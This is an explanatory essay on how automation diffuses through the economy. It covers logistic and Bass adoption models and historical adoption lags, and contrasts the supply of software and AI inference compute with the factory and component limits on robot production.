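# How fast automation spreads through the economy, and why software and machines scale at different rates

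## What diffusion is and how it is measured

Automation is the use of machines and software to do work that people would otherwise do. A new kind of automation changes an economy only as firms and households take it up. Diffusion is the economists' term for a technology's spread from first use to general use among people, firms and tasks. It has usually been slow. Electric motors and telephones took decades to become common, and artificial intelligence (AI) and robots have revived the question of what causes such delays and whether they will last as long this time. Before a technology has much effect, someone must supply it, buyers must find it worth the cost, firms must rearrange their work around it, and in fields such as medicine regulators must allow it. The differences between software and machines begin with supply.

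People who disagree about how fast a technology spread are often dating different events: when it first worked, when buyers could get it in quantity, when most of its potential users had it, or when it showed up in economic output. These dates are far apart for the American farm tractor. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) dates the first tractor to 1892. According to the economist Nancy Stokey's review of the evidence, *Technology diffusion* (2021), tractors came into use from 1910, with very little adoption before 1920 and a steady rise from then until 1960. Only 4% of American farms had one in 1920, according to Arena Magazine, though farm mechanisation would eventually add 8% to American GDP. The tractor therefore took nearly seventy years to spread counting from 1892, or forty counting from 1920.

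### The S-curve

Plot the share of potential users who have a technology against time and the line usually looks like a stretched S: flat, then steep, then flat again. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of users at time t, t0 is the time when the share reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. The formula follows from assuming only that the share grows in proportion to both the share who have the technology and the share who do not: ds/dt = k·s·(1 − s). At the start almost everyone is a non-user, so growth is close to exponential at rate k. Growth slows near the end because few non-users remain.

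Rewriting the formula as the ratio of users to non-users, s/(1 − s) = exp(k(t − t0)), shows how long the steep part lasts. The ratio is 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k. With k = 0.5 per year, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 8.8 years. The earlier climb from 1% to 10% takes 4.8 years, and a casual observer could miss the growth for most of that time.

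The classic application is Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, which Stokey recounts. Griliches added a ceiling to the formula, since farmers in some regions would never plant hybrids on all their land, and fitted a separate curve to each of 132 farming districts in 31 states. The R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) was above 0.90 in every district. The date at which hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage ranged from 1935 in parts of Iowa and Illinois to 1949 in parts of Alabama. Adoption began later in some places because breeders had to develop a new variety for each region, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected to earn the most, so for years many farmers had nothing suitable to buy. Once seed was on sale, farmers adopted it faster where it raised yields more.

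Industrial equipment also spread at very uneven speeds. Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study, also in Stokey's review, followed twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, all but one of which required heavy new equipment. The time it took for half of the larger firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable, and more slowly when it cost more relative to their assets.

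A logistic curve is much better at describing past adoption than at forecasting future adoption. While adoption is low, a technology that will eventually reach 20% of users and one that will reach 100% can produce nearly identical data, because both are still on the exponential part of the curve. The ceiling can be estimated from the data only once growth starts to slow.

### Why adoption takes this shape

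Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes two main families of models that explain why adoption is slow. In "epidemic" models, it is slow because people have not heard of the technology or do not know how to use it, and they learn from those who do. In "probit" models, it is slow because firms differ in their goals and abilities, so the same product is worth buying for some firms years before it is for others.

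The best-known model of the learning kind comes from Frank Bass, who introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven consumer durables. Write F for the share who have already bought. In the Bass model, the chance that a remaining non-buyer buys in the next short interval is p + qF. The constant p covers people who buy regardless of what others do, and q measures the pull of previous buyers. Multiplying by the share who have not bought yet gives the growth of F:

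dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

If p is very small, this is nearly the logistic curve again, with q in place of k. If q is smaller than p, there is no S-curve and sales are highest on the first day. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films. When q is larger than p, sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), a formula given in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models by Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026). The teaching note uses an example with p = 0.1 and q = 0.41, which puts the peak about 2.8 periods after launch. Lowering p to 0.01 with the same q moves the peak to 8.8 periods, so a shortage of people willing to go first can delay everyone else for a long time.

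Lilien and colleagues also warn of a bias in forecasting with the model. Researchers have mostly fitted it to products that succeeded, so a forecaster who borrows p and q from an earlier product implicitly assumes that the new one will succeed too.

The other account does not require learning. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits the economic historian Paul David with showing in 1969 that differences among adopters can produce an S-curve by themselves. In this account, each firm buys once the cost falls below what the technology is worth to it. Most firms place a middling value on the technology, while a few value it much more or much less. As the cost falls, adoption is slow while only the few firms with the highest valuations buy, speeds up when the cost reaches the middle group, and slows again when only the firms with the lowest valuations remain.

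The share of firms for which buying pays follows a logistic curve exactly if the cost falls at a steady rate g and the logarithm of the technology's value to each firm follows a logistic distribution (a bell shape close to the normal one) with spread σ. The curve then has k = g/σ, so adoption is faster when the cost falls faster or when the technology's value varies less between firms. If the cost falls by about 18% a year (g = 0.2) and σ is 0.4, k is 0.5, as in the earlier nine-year case. Over those nine years the cost falls to roughly a sixth of its starting level, matching the roughly sixfold gap in value between a firm near the top of the range and one near the bottom.

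A single S-curve can't show whether a product spreads because buyers influence one another or because they differ in what they will pay. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003) point out in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* that the Bass equation can be derived from either set of assumptions, so a good fit is evidence for neither. They instead compared many curves for consumer durables in 28 countries, using the ratio q/p, which measures how pronounced the S is. The ratio was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, which is consistent with people buying when they can afford to. It was also higher for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have good reason to wait and see what others choose. Both mechanisms seem to be at work, and the mix matters for pricing. A seller who can count on buyers to persuade one another has a reason to start with a low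 price and raise it later. If buyers simply differ in what they will pay, it makes more sense to start with a high price and lower it.

### Breadth and depth of use

The measures so far track breadth of use, which is how many firms or people use a technology at all. Depth of use is how much of their work they do with it, and it can lag far behind breadth.

Battisti and Stoneman, in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer-controlled machine tools in British metalworking and engineering. Firms bought a few of these tools and kept their old machines running, so the spread within each firm lagged behind the spread from firm to firm. Many years after the first firm installed one, most firms could be using the tools while the industry still made only a small part of its output on them.

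Most firms can use a technology without it having much effect on the economy. If 80% of firms each use it for 10% of their work, it touches 8% of all work. If it saves a quarter of the time on that work, the total saving is 2%. The share of firms that use AI, when reported in a headline, therefore measures only the breadth of adoption.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve (an S-curve) once the measure includes depth, or how intensively people use them. The share of people using a technology cannot rise above 100%, but electricity use per person has no such ceiling and can keep rising for a century after the last house is connected.

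### Adoption lags over two centuries

For long historical comparisons, economists often use the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given firm, industry or country. The standard estimate for countries comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two hundred years and found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer inventions.

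Comin and Hobijn inferred the average lag of 45 years from the shape of each country's usage data, not from records of first use. When a technology arrives, its use grows fast and then settles towards a long-run trend. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have started recently, while one already on the trend must have started long ago. The lags varied widely. In the 2008 draft of the paper, the average was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18%.

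Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimated depth. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanical spindles (invented in 1779) to 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. They then compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is one of them, with the rest of the world. With each later year of invention, the lag shrank by 0.76% in the Western group and by 1.06% elsewhere. Their fitted trend implies that an invention of 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 to reach a typical country outside the group. For an invention of 1980, the gap had nearly closed, with lags of about 11 and 14 years.

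New technologies now reach almost every country quickly, but the gap in depth, meaning how intensively countries use them, has widened. On the same kind of trend, non-Western countries used an 1820 technology about 55% as intensively as Western ones, and a 1980 technology only about 25% as intensively. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the trends in adoption speed and depth together account for three quarters of the widening in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000, with depth driving the widening in the twentieth century.

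I would be a mistake to carry the 45-year figure straight over to a new technology in a rich country.

The average lag covers all countries, most of them poor, and measures when a technology first arrives, not when it comes into general use. Some of the decline in lags is also an artifact of the data. A technology invented in 1983 cannot have a sixty-year lag in data that end a few decades later, and its average leaves out countries that have not adopted it yet.

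The choice of starting date matters as well. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, updated the estimates for the World Intellectual Property Organization with 31 technologies, and again found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. But the paper counts from the commercial launch of 4G in Norway in 2009, a General Motors prototype of an electric car in 1973, and a solar cell at Bell Labs in 1954. Part of the difference is therefore the time it takes to turn a working technology into a product people can buy.

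Fink and colleagues also report that the old divergence in depth has reversed for mobile networks, with poorer countries catching up. But their data for these networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, so the data don't show that poorer countries are catching up in use.

### Programs and machines

The curves in this section describe demand, on the assumption that anyone who wants the technology can get it. This is nearly true of a program, which is a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. The marginal cost of a copy, or the cost of supplying one more, is close to zero, although running a large AI model also takes computing capacity. A tractor's design is also non-rival, since a second factory can work from the same drawings as the first, but the tractor itself is rival because it can't plough two fields at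 once. Each additional tractor also requires steel, components, labour and factory time.

Machines therefore spread only as fast as producers can add them to the capital stock, which is all the machines, buildings, software and other durable assets in use at a given time. Suppose buyers will eventually want 10 million robots, and factories can build 500,000 a year. Reaching 90% of that total takes 18 years, even if every buyer is eager and no robot wears out. To follow the nine-year curve instead, factories would have to deliver 1.25 million robots in the peak year, because a logistic curve with k = 0.5 rises by an eighth of the market per year at its steepest point. After that peak, first-time purchases fall, and much of the new factory capacity is needed only for replacements.

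## Supplying software: instant copies, limited computing capacity

A software company pays once to develop a program and can spread that cost over all its users. If development costs F, the average cost per user is F/n + c, where n is the number of users and c is the marginal cost of a copy. With F at $100 million and c close to zero, the cost per user is about $100 with a million users and $1 with a hundred million.

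Software is cheap to deliver because users bear most of the cost. They already own the phones and computers it runs on, and they pay for the electricity and the internet connection. Updates use the same devices and connections. When a program runs on its developer's servers, as a web service does, everyone gets the new version the next time they load the page. Phone apps that update themselves usually take days. Large firms can take much longer because their administrators test each version first, not because copies are scarce.

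### Copying a way of working

Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007), in *Scale without Mass*, argued that once software controls the work, a company can copy its way of working almost as easily as the software itself. In one of their cases, the American pharmacy chain CVS was worried in 2002 about how many customers it was losing. Its computers checked each prescription for drug safety about an hour before pick-up, and then checked the customer's insurance. The insurance check ran into problems for 17% of prescriptions, and staff could resolve most of these only with the customer, who had already left. CVS moved the insurance check to when the customer handed in the prescription, and wrote the new order of steps into its pharmacy software. Within a year, more than 4,000 pharmacies were working the new way.

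A year is quick for a chain of that size, though the software could have reached every shop overnight. Presumably staff needed the rest of the time to change how they worked.

Copying another firm's way of working is much harder than copying software. In October 2000 the discount retailer Kmart announced a $1.7 billion overhaul of its facilities and computer systems, aiming to adopt many of the processes of its more efficient rival Walmart. A year later it wrote off $130 million of the new assets, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy. Kmart had other troubles, so its case alone proves little. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite an estimate that a firm's own practices and training account for at least 80% of the cost of such projects, which leaves at most 20% for the software that a rival can buy.

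If this is right, firms with good processes should grow quickly at their rivals' expense, and a firm with a better process should be able to overtake them just as quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found both patterns in American data. From the mid-1990s, industries that used more information technology became more concentrated, and their firms changed places in the sales rankings more often. This is only a correlation across industries, and much else changed in that decade. A later study, *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used census data on about 5,000 firms and found that investment in information technology raised sales more than employment, as expected if firms can copy a process without hiring in proportion. The study's further tests suggest that the technology was the cause.

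### How many copies of an AI model can run

An AI model is also a file, and its owner can copy it as cheaply as any other, but running the copy costs money. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The leading models are far too large to run on a phone or laptop, so the supplier has to provide the chips and electricity for every answer, and c in the cost formula is no longer close to zero.

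The number of copies that can work at once therefore has a ceiling:

copies that can run = inference compute available / compute per copy

Inference compute is the computing capacity used to run a trained model. The amount each copy needs depends on the model, the chip and how fast the copy has to work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a way to measure it. The firm replays recorded sessions of coding agents (AI systems that work through a programming task in many steps) and runs more agents at once until the responses become too slow.

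In a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, one GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second each, according to NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Thirty tokens is about 22 words, so each agent writes several times faster than a person reads. A megawatt supports 61,400 such agents, or about 16 watts each, roughly what an LED bulb uses. That figure leaves out cooling, networking and the other processors in the building, so a real data centre needs more power per agent.

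Now take a large cluster. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, was the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. In June Epoch AI projected that the site would reach the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in July. The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip that serves as the industry's unit of account. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so the site is equivalent to about 440,000 GB300s:

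440,000 chips × 57.5 agents per chip ≈ 25 million agents

That would require every chip to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, with none left for training. The most capable models need more computing per copy. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300-equivalents could be built from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which currently limits chip production. According to a summary of the full report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, this hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. If "billions" means about two billion, a frontier agent uses roughly 12 to 60 times as much computing as an efficient open one. Colossus 2 would then run between 400,000 and 2 million frontier agents.

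An operator can also run more agents by running each one more slowly. At 20 tokens a second per agent instead of 30, a megawatt of GB300s supports 91,507 agents, the trade publication Forkast reported. Total output is about 1.8 million tokens a second at either speed, so over this range the operator is dividing a nearly fixed flow of tokens among more or fewer agents. At much higher speeds per agent, total output falls, because chips work most efficiently when they serve many requests together.

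These figures can't be read as numbers of human workers, because an agent can work all night but may also spend hours on a task that it then fails. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated a human equivalent for OpenAI by dividing the tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. The result was about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that AI could already do.

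### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

Developers build their largest clusters partly to train new models, and the same chips can run a model once its training ends. Training processes trillions of tokens within a few months, far more than a single copy of the model could process in that time.

A standard approximation makes this exact. For a model with P parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training takes about 6P arithmetic operations per token, and running the model takes about 2P. A cluster that trains on D tokens in T seconds must perform 6PD/T operations a second. One copy that handles s tokens a second needs 2Ps. Dividing the first by the second gives:

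copies = 3D / (T × s)

In this calculation, the number of copies does not depend on the size of the model. If the training data come to 30 trillion tokens, training lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and each copy runs at 30 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 350,000 copies.

The formula assumes that chips do arithmetic as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it. They are usually less efficient when generating text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore rates chips on their memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. In the Artificial Analysis test, the H200, from NVIDIA's previous generation, runs only 1.4 agents per chip. The GB300 runs about forty times as many with roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic speed. Tuning explains some of that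 gap. NVIDIA supplied the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis wrote its own for the H200 and cautions that these may leave more room for improvement.

### Growth in capacity and the falling cost of capability

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled during 2025.

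Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure covers all the chips in use, over a period that includes the surge of 2023. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will settle at that rate too.

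The number of agents that can run grows faster than this, because newer chips are better suited to running models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity by the usual arithmetic measure grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. The trend may continue with NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin. NVIDIA reports up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 system, but this is a maximum that NVIDIA measured itself, at a single high speed (160 tokens a second for each user).

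Meanwhile, developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. *The plunging price of thought*, a report by Emberson and Roodman also summarised in Epoch AI's collection, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Work that cost $1,000 at the start would cost about $77 a year later and $6 the year after that. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that fast. The rate depends heavily on the level of performance, and other Epoch AI estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

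Last year's AI becomes cheap very quickly, but most of the demand seems to be for this year's best AI, which does not. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Data centres, power and chip plants

Extra computing capacity comes from building data centres. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and builders open them in stages. Epoch AI's site records show that Colossus 2 had no working capacity in February 2025, the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October, and 560,000 by April 2026. Other projects are slower; Meta's Hyperion site was in the records by December 2024, but the June 2026 projections had nothing running there until 2028.

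Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, a site Amazon built for Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s in mid-2026 and drew about 1.1 gigawatts. It cost an estimated $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024 (3.3-fold a year), while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). More efficient chips account for the 1.4-fold difference. For the rest of the growth in computing, builders have had to add buildings, transformers and electricity.

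Securing electricity for a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power plant completed in 2023 began commercial operation about five years after requesting a grid connection. A data centre joins the grid as a customer rather than a generator, but it depends on generators for its power. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, as Elon Musk's xAI did with gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis.

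Chip plants take even longer to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Such a long lag between committing resources and getting the first output is a serious problem in a market that grows so fast. If demand grows g-fold a year and construction takes L years, the builder has to plan for a market g^L times today's size. At 2.5-fold growth, that is about 6 times for a two-year data centre and 25 times for a chip plant that takes three and a half years. Better chip designs supply part of the increase without new factories, but a manufacturer that builds for continued growth at this rate could still go bankrupt if growth slows. A cautious manufacturer will build less, leaving too few chips if growth continues.

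### What scarce capacity costs a supplier

Revenue at the AI company Anthropic rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Few companies that make physical goods could increase their sales twelvefold in a year. Anthropic could because its software can be copied instantly, and because it could rent data centres that other companies had already built.

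Renting computing capacity was expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to capacity bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme, so the operating margin without those charges and stock-based pay is better evidence of the effect of computing costs. That margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term contracts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, or more than half of its revenue, although some of that pays for training.

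Price cuts reduced revenue surprisingly little. Anthropic attributed a decrease of about $600 million to contract discounts and lower prices on new models, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion that quarter. The cost of a fixed level of capability halves in little more than a quarter, so customers' bills should have shrunk much more if they had been content with the same capability. They seem to spend most of the savings on better models and more use.

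To replace the short-term contracts, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Only $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's rate of computing spending, spending the full amount would take more than twenty years, so the commitments make sense only if the company expects to keep growing very fast. Steelmakers and electricity companies sign contracts like these, but a traditional software company has no reason to.

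The supply of AI thus grows partly like software and partly like heavy industry. A better model, or a better way of running one, spreads like software because any operator can load it onto chips it already has. Artificial Analysis saw the settings for running DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release. The total amount of computing grows like heavy industry, though at 2.5-fold a year, far faster than normal for heavy industry. Unlike most industrial equipment, the chips don't need retooling, so a data centre used to answer customer emails today can be used to write software tomorrow.

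## Supplying machines: factories, components and falling costs

If a developer released software tomorrow that let robots do most manual work, every robot with suitable hardware could have it within days. After that, the spread of automation would depend on how fast factories could build more robots.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, tried to work out how fast that could be. They began with estimates of how many robots the world made in 2025:

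| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids (roughly human in shape) | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

A quantity that doubles every 6 months quadruples each year, while one that doubles every 98 months grows about 9% a year. If all these trends continued, humanoid production would overtake quadruped production, reaching about 75 million a year in 2031 compared with 24 million for quadrupeds.

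Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid trend that far. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and that demand is a poor guide to what employers will buy. Still, humanoids have grown faster than many products did at a similar stage, and their makers have not yet invested much in automated production lines.

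The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers use these robots for inspection and security. Unitree, a Chinese company with about 40% of the world market, and its domestic rivals have cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics. The cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Factories were already making robotic arms in numbers approaching hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s.

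### Humanoid production in 2026

So far the humanoid trend has nearly held. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* also put the 2025 total at 16,000. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, or a doubling roughly every seven months.

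Some forecasters expected much less. In April, TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese output would not quite double. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 humanoid robots.

The counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 humanoids. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since Counterpoint includes Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels. Tao and Zhang (2026) reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that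 a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, far more than any independent tracker counted.

Two Chinese companies make most of these robots. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with about 9,700 in the first half and Unitree with more than 7,000, together three quarters of the world total. AgiBot's total production rose from 5,000 to 10,000 in the three months to late March, according to TrendForce, and reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is roughly 1,700 robots a month in both periods, so AgiBot's monthly output seems to have grown little since the spring, and other makers probably account for most of the recent growth. One of them, UBTECH, raised its 2026 target for its main industrial model from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

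Unitree has committed to building capacity for 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year. The humanoid capacity would be nearly fourteen times the number it sold in 2025, which was about 5,500. Raising the money should not be hard. Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026 at 150.80 yuan, and they were trading at more than four times that price in late October, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*.

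American makers are far behind in volume. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites an estimate from Unitree's prospectus that Figure AI and Agility Robotics, two of the best-funded American companies, each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025. Another, 1X, opened a factory in May 2026 designed to make about 10,000 a year.

### What sudden demand did to production in wartime

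None of this growth came from robots that could replace most manual workers. If such robots existed, demand would jump, and producers would have nearly unlimited money to expand. Denain and Rivière estimated how producers would respond by looking at wars, when governments suddenly wanted as much of a complex product as industry could make. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock, so 1.25 means growth of 25% a year. The last column is the factor after the shock divided by the factor before it.

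| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

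Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the most comparable cases, which exclude the highest (synthetic rubber) and the lowest (drones). If output grows by a factor of m a year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln m months. Quadruped output grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, so a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1 and cut the doubling time from 10 months to between 5 and 7. Denain and Rivière give 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as arms and drones.

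The estimate for humanoids assumes that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when production reaches about 200,000 a year and the demand shock occurs. Three years at wartime speed-ups would then raise production to 10 to 30 million a year.

The drone figure of 32% growth a year looks too low for Ukraine. Makers of first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, started in artisan workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year, which growth of 32% a year cannot explain. That rate is close to the growth of the whole drone market, so Ukraine's output probably grew much faster than the table shows. These drones are also far simpler than humanoids, and their makers at first needed no traditional factory.

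The wartime range could be too high or too low for robots. A machine that could do most manual work would be worth far more than fighter planes or shells, so companies would have a stronger reason to solve supply problems quickly. But nobody could order a car company to make humanoids for private buyers, as a wartime government can with tanks. Money and urgency also don't remove every delay. Even with huge government funding and a war to win, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

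### Building or refitting a factory

The first delay is the construction lag, the time between committing resources to a factory and its first output. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. From this, Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months at best, though 10 to 12 is more usual. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, so refitting an old one is attractive there. A full refit of an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

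Agility's RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory, makes between 150 and 500 humanoid robots a year but has a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that it could make 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At 0.09 robots per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas.

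That estimate assumes a density far higher than RoboFab has achieved. At RoboFab's best current output, the same 10 million robots would need about thirteen times the space. The staffing estimate is even less reliable. Denain and Rivière suggest 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run the plants, based on battery and car factories. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, which scales up to nearly 800,000. Large plants need fewer workers per robot than small ones, but they would need far fewer than RoboFab plans to match Denain and Rivière's estimate.

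Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is a test of how fast a car plant can switch to building robots. Early in 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would wind down the Model S and Model X and use their space there for its humanoid robot, Optimus. In October Tesla said the line had begun early production (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The switch therefore took about nine months, well within the range for a refit.

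Tesla designed its Optimus line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate because parts of the design are still changing. He expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), Tesla has not disclosed how many robots the line has made, and it left the space for Optimus capacity blank in its quarterly report. Musk's dates may be too optimistic, as was his prediction that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. Tesla is building a second line in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year.

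### The parts that run out first

Musk told investors in July 2026 that for Optimus "there is no existing supply chain", and in October that each robot has about 10,000 parts. The scarcest part sets the limit on output:

most robots per year = yearly supply of the part / number of that part in each robot

Most parts for humanoid robots are easy to supply. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are similarly plentiful.

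The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer trades speed for force, so that the motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, carry heavy loads at joints such as the thigh. Manufacturers make about 3 million of these a year, and the low- to mid-range humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses 6:

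3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, with 2 million made each year and 4 in each robot. The limits for other parts are higher:

| Part | Humanoids per year if robots took the entire supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for tight spaces such as wrists) | 1,000,000 |
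| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (which track a joint's position) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

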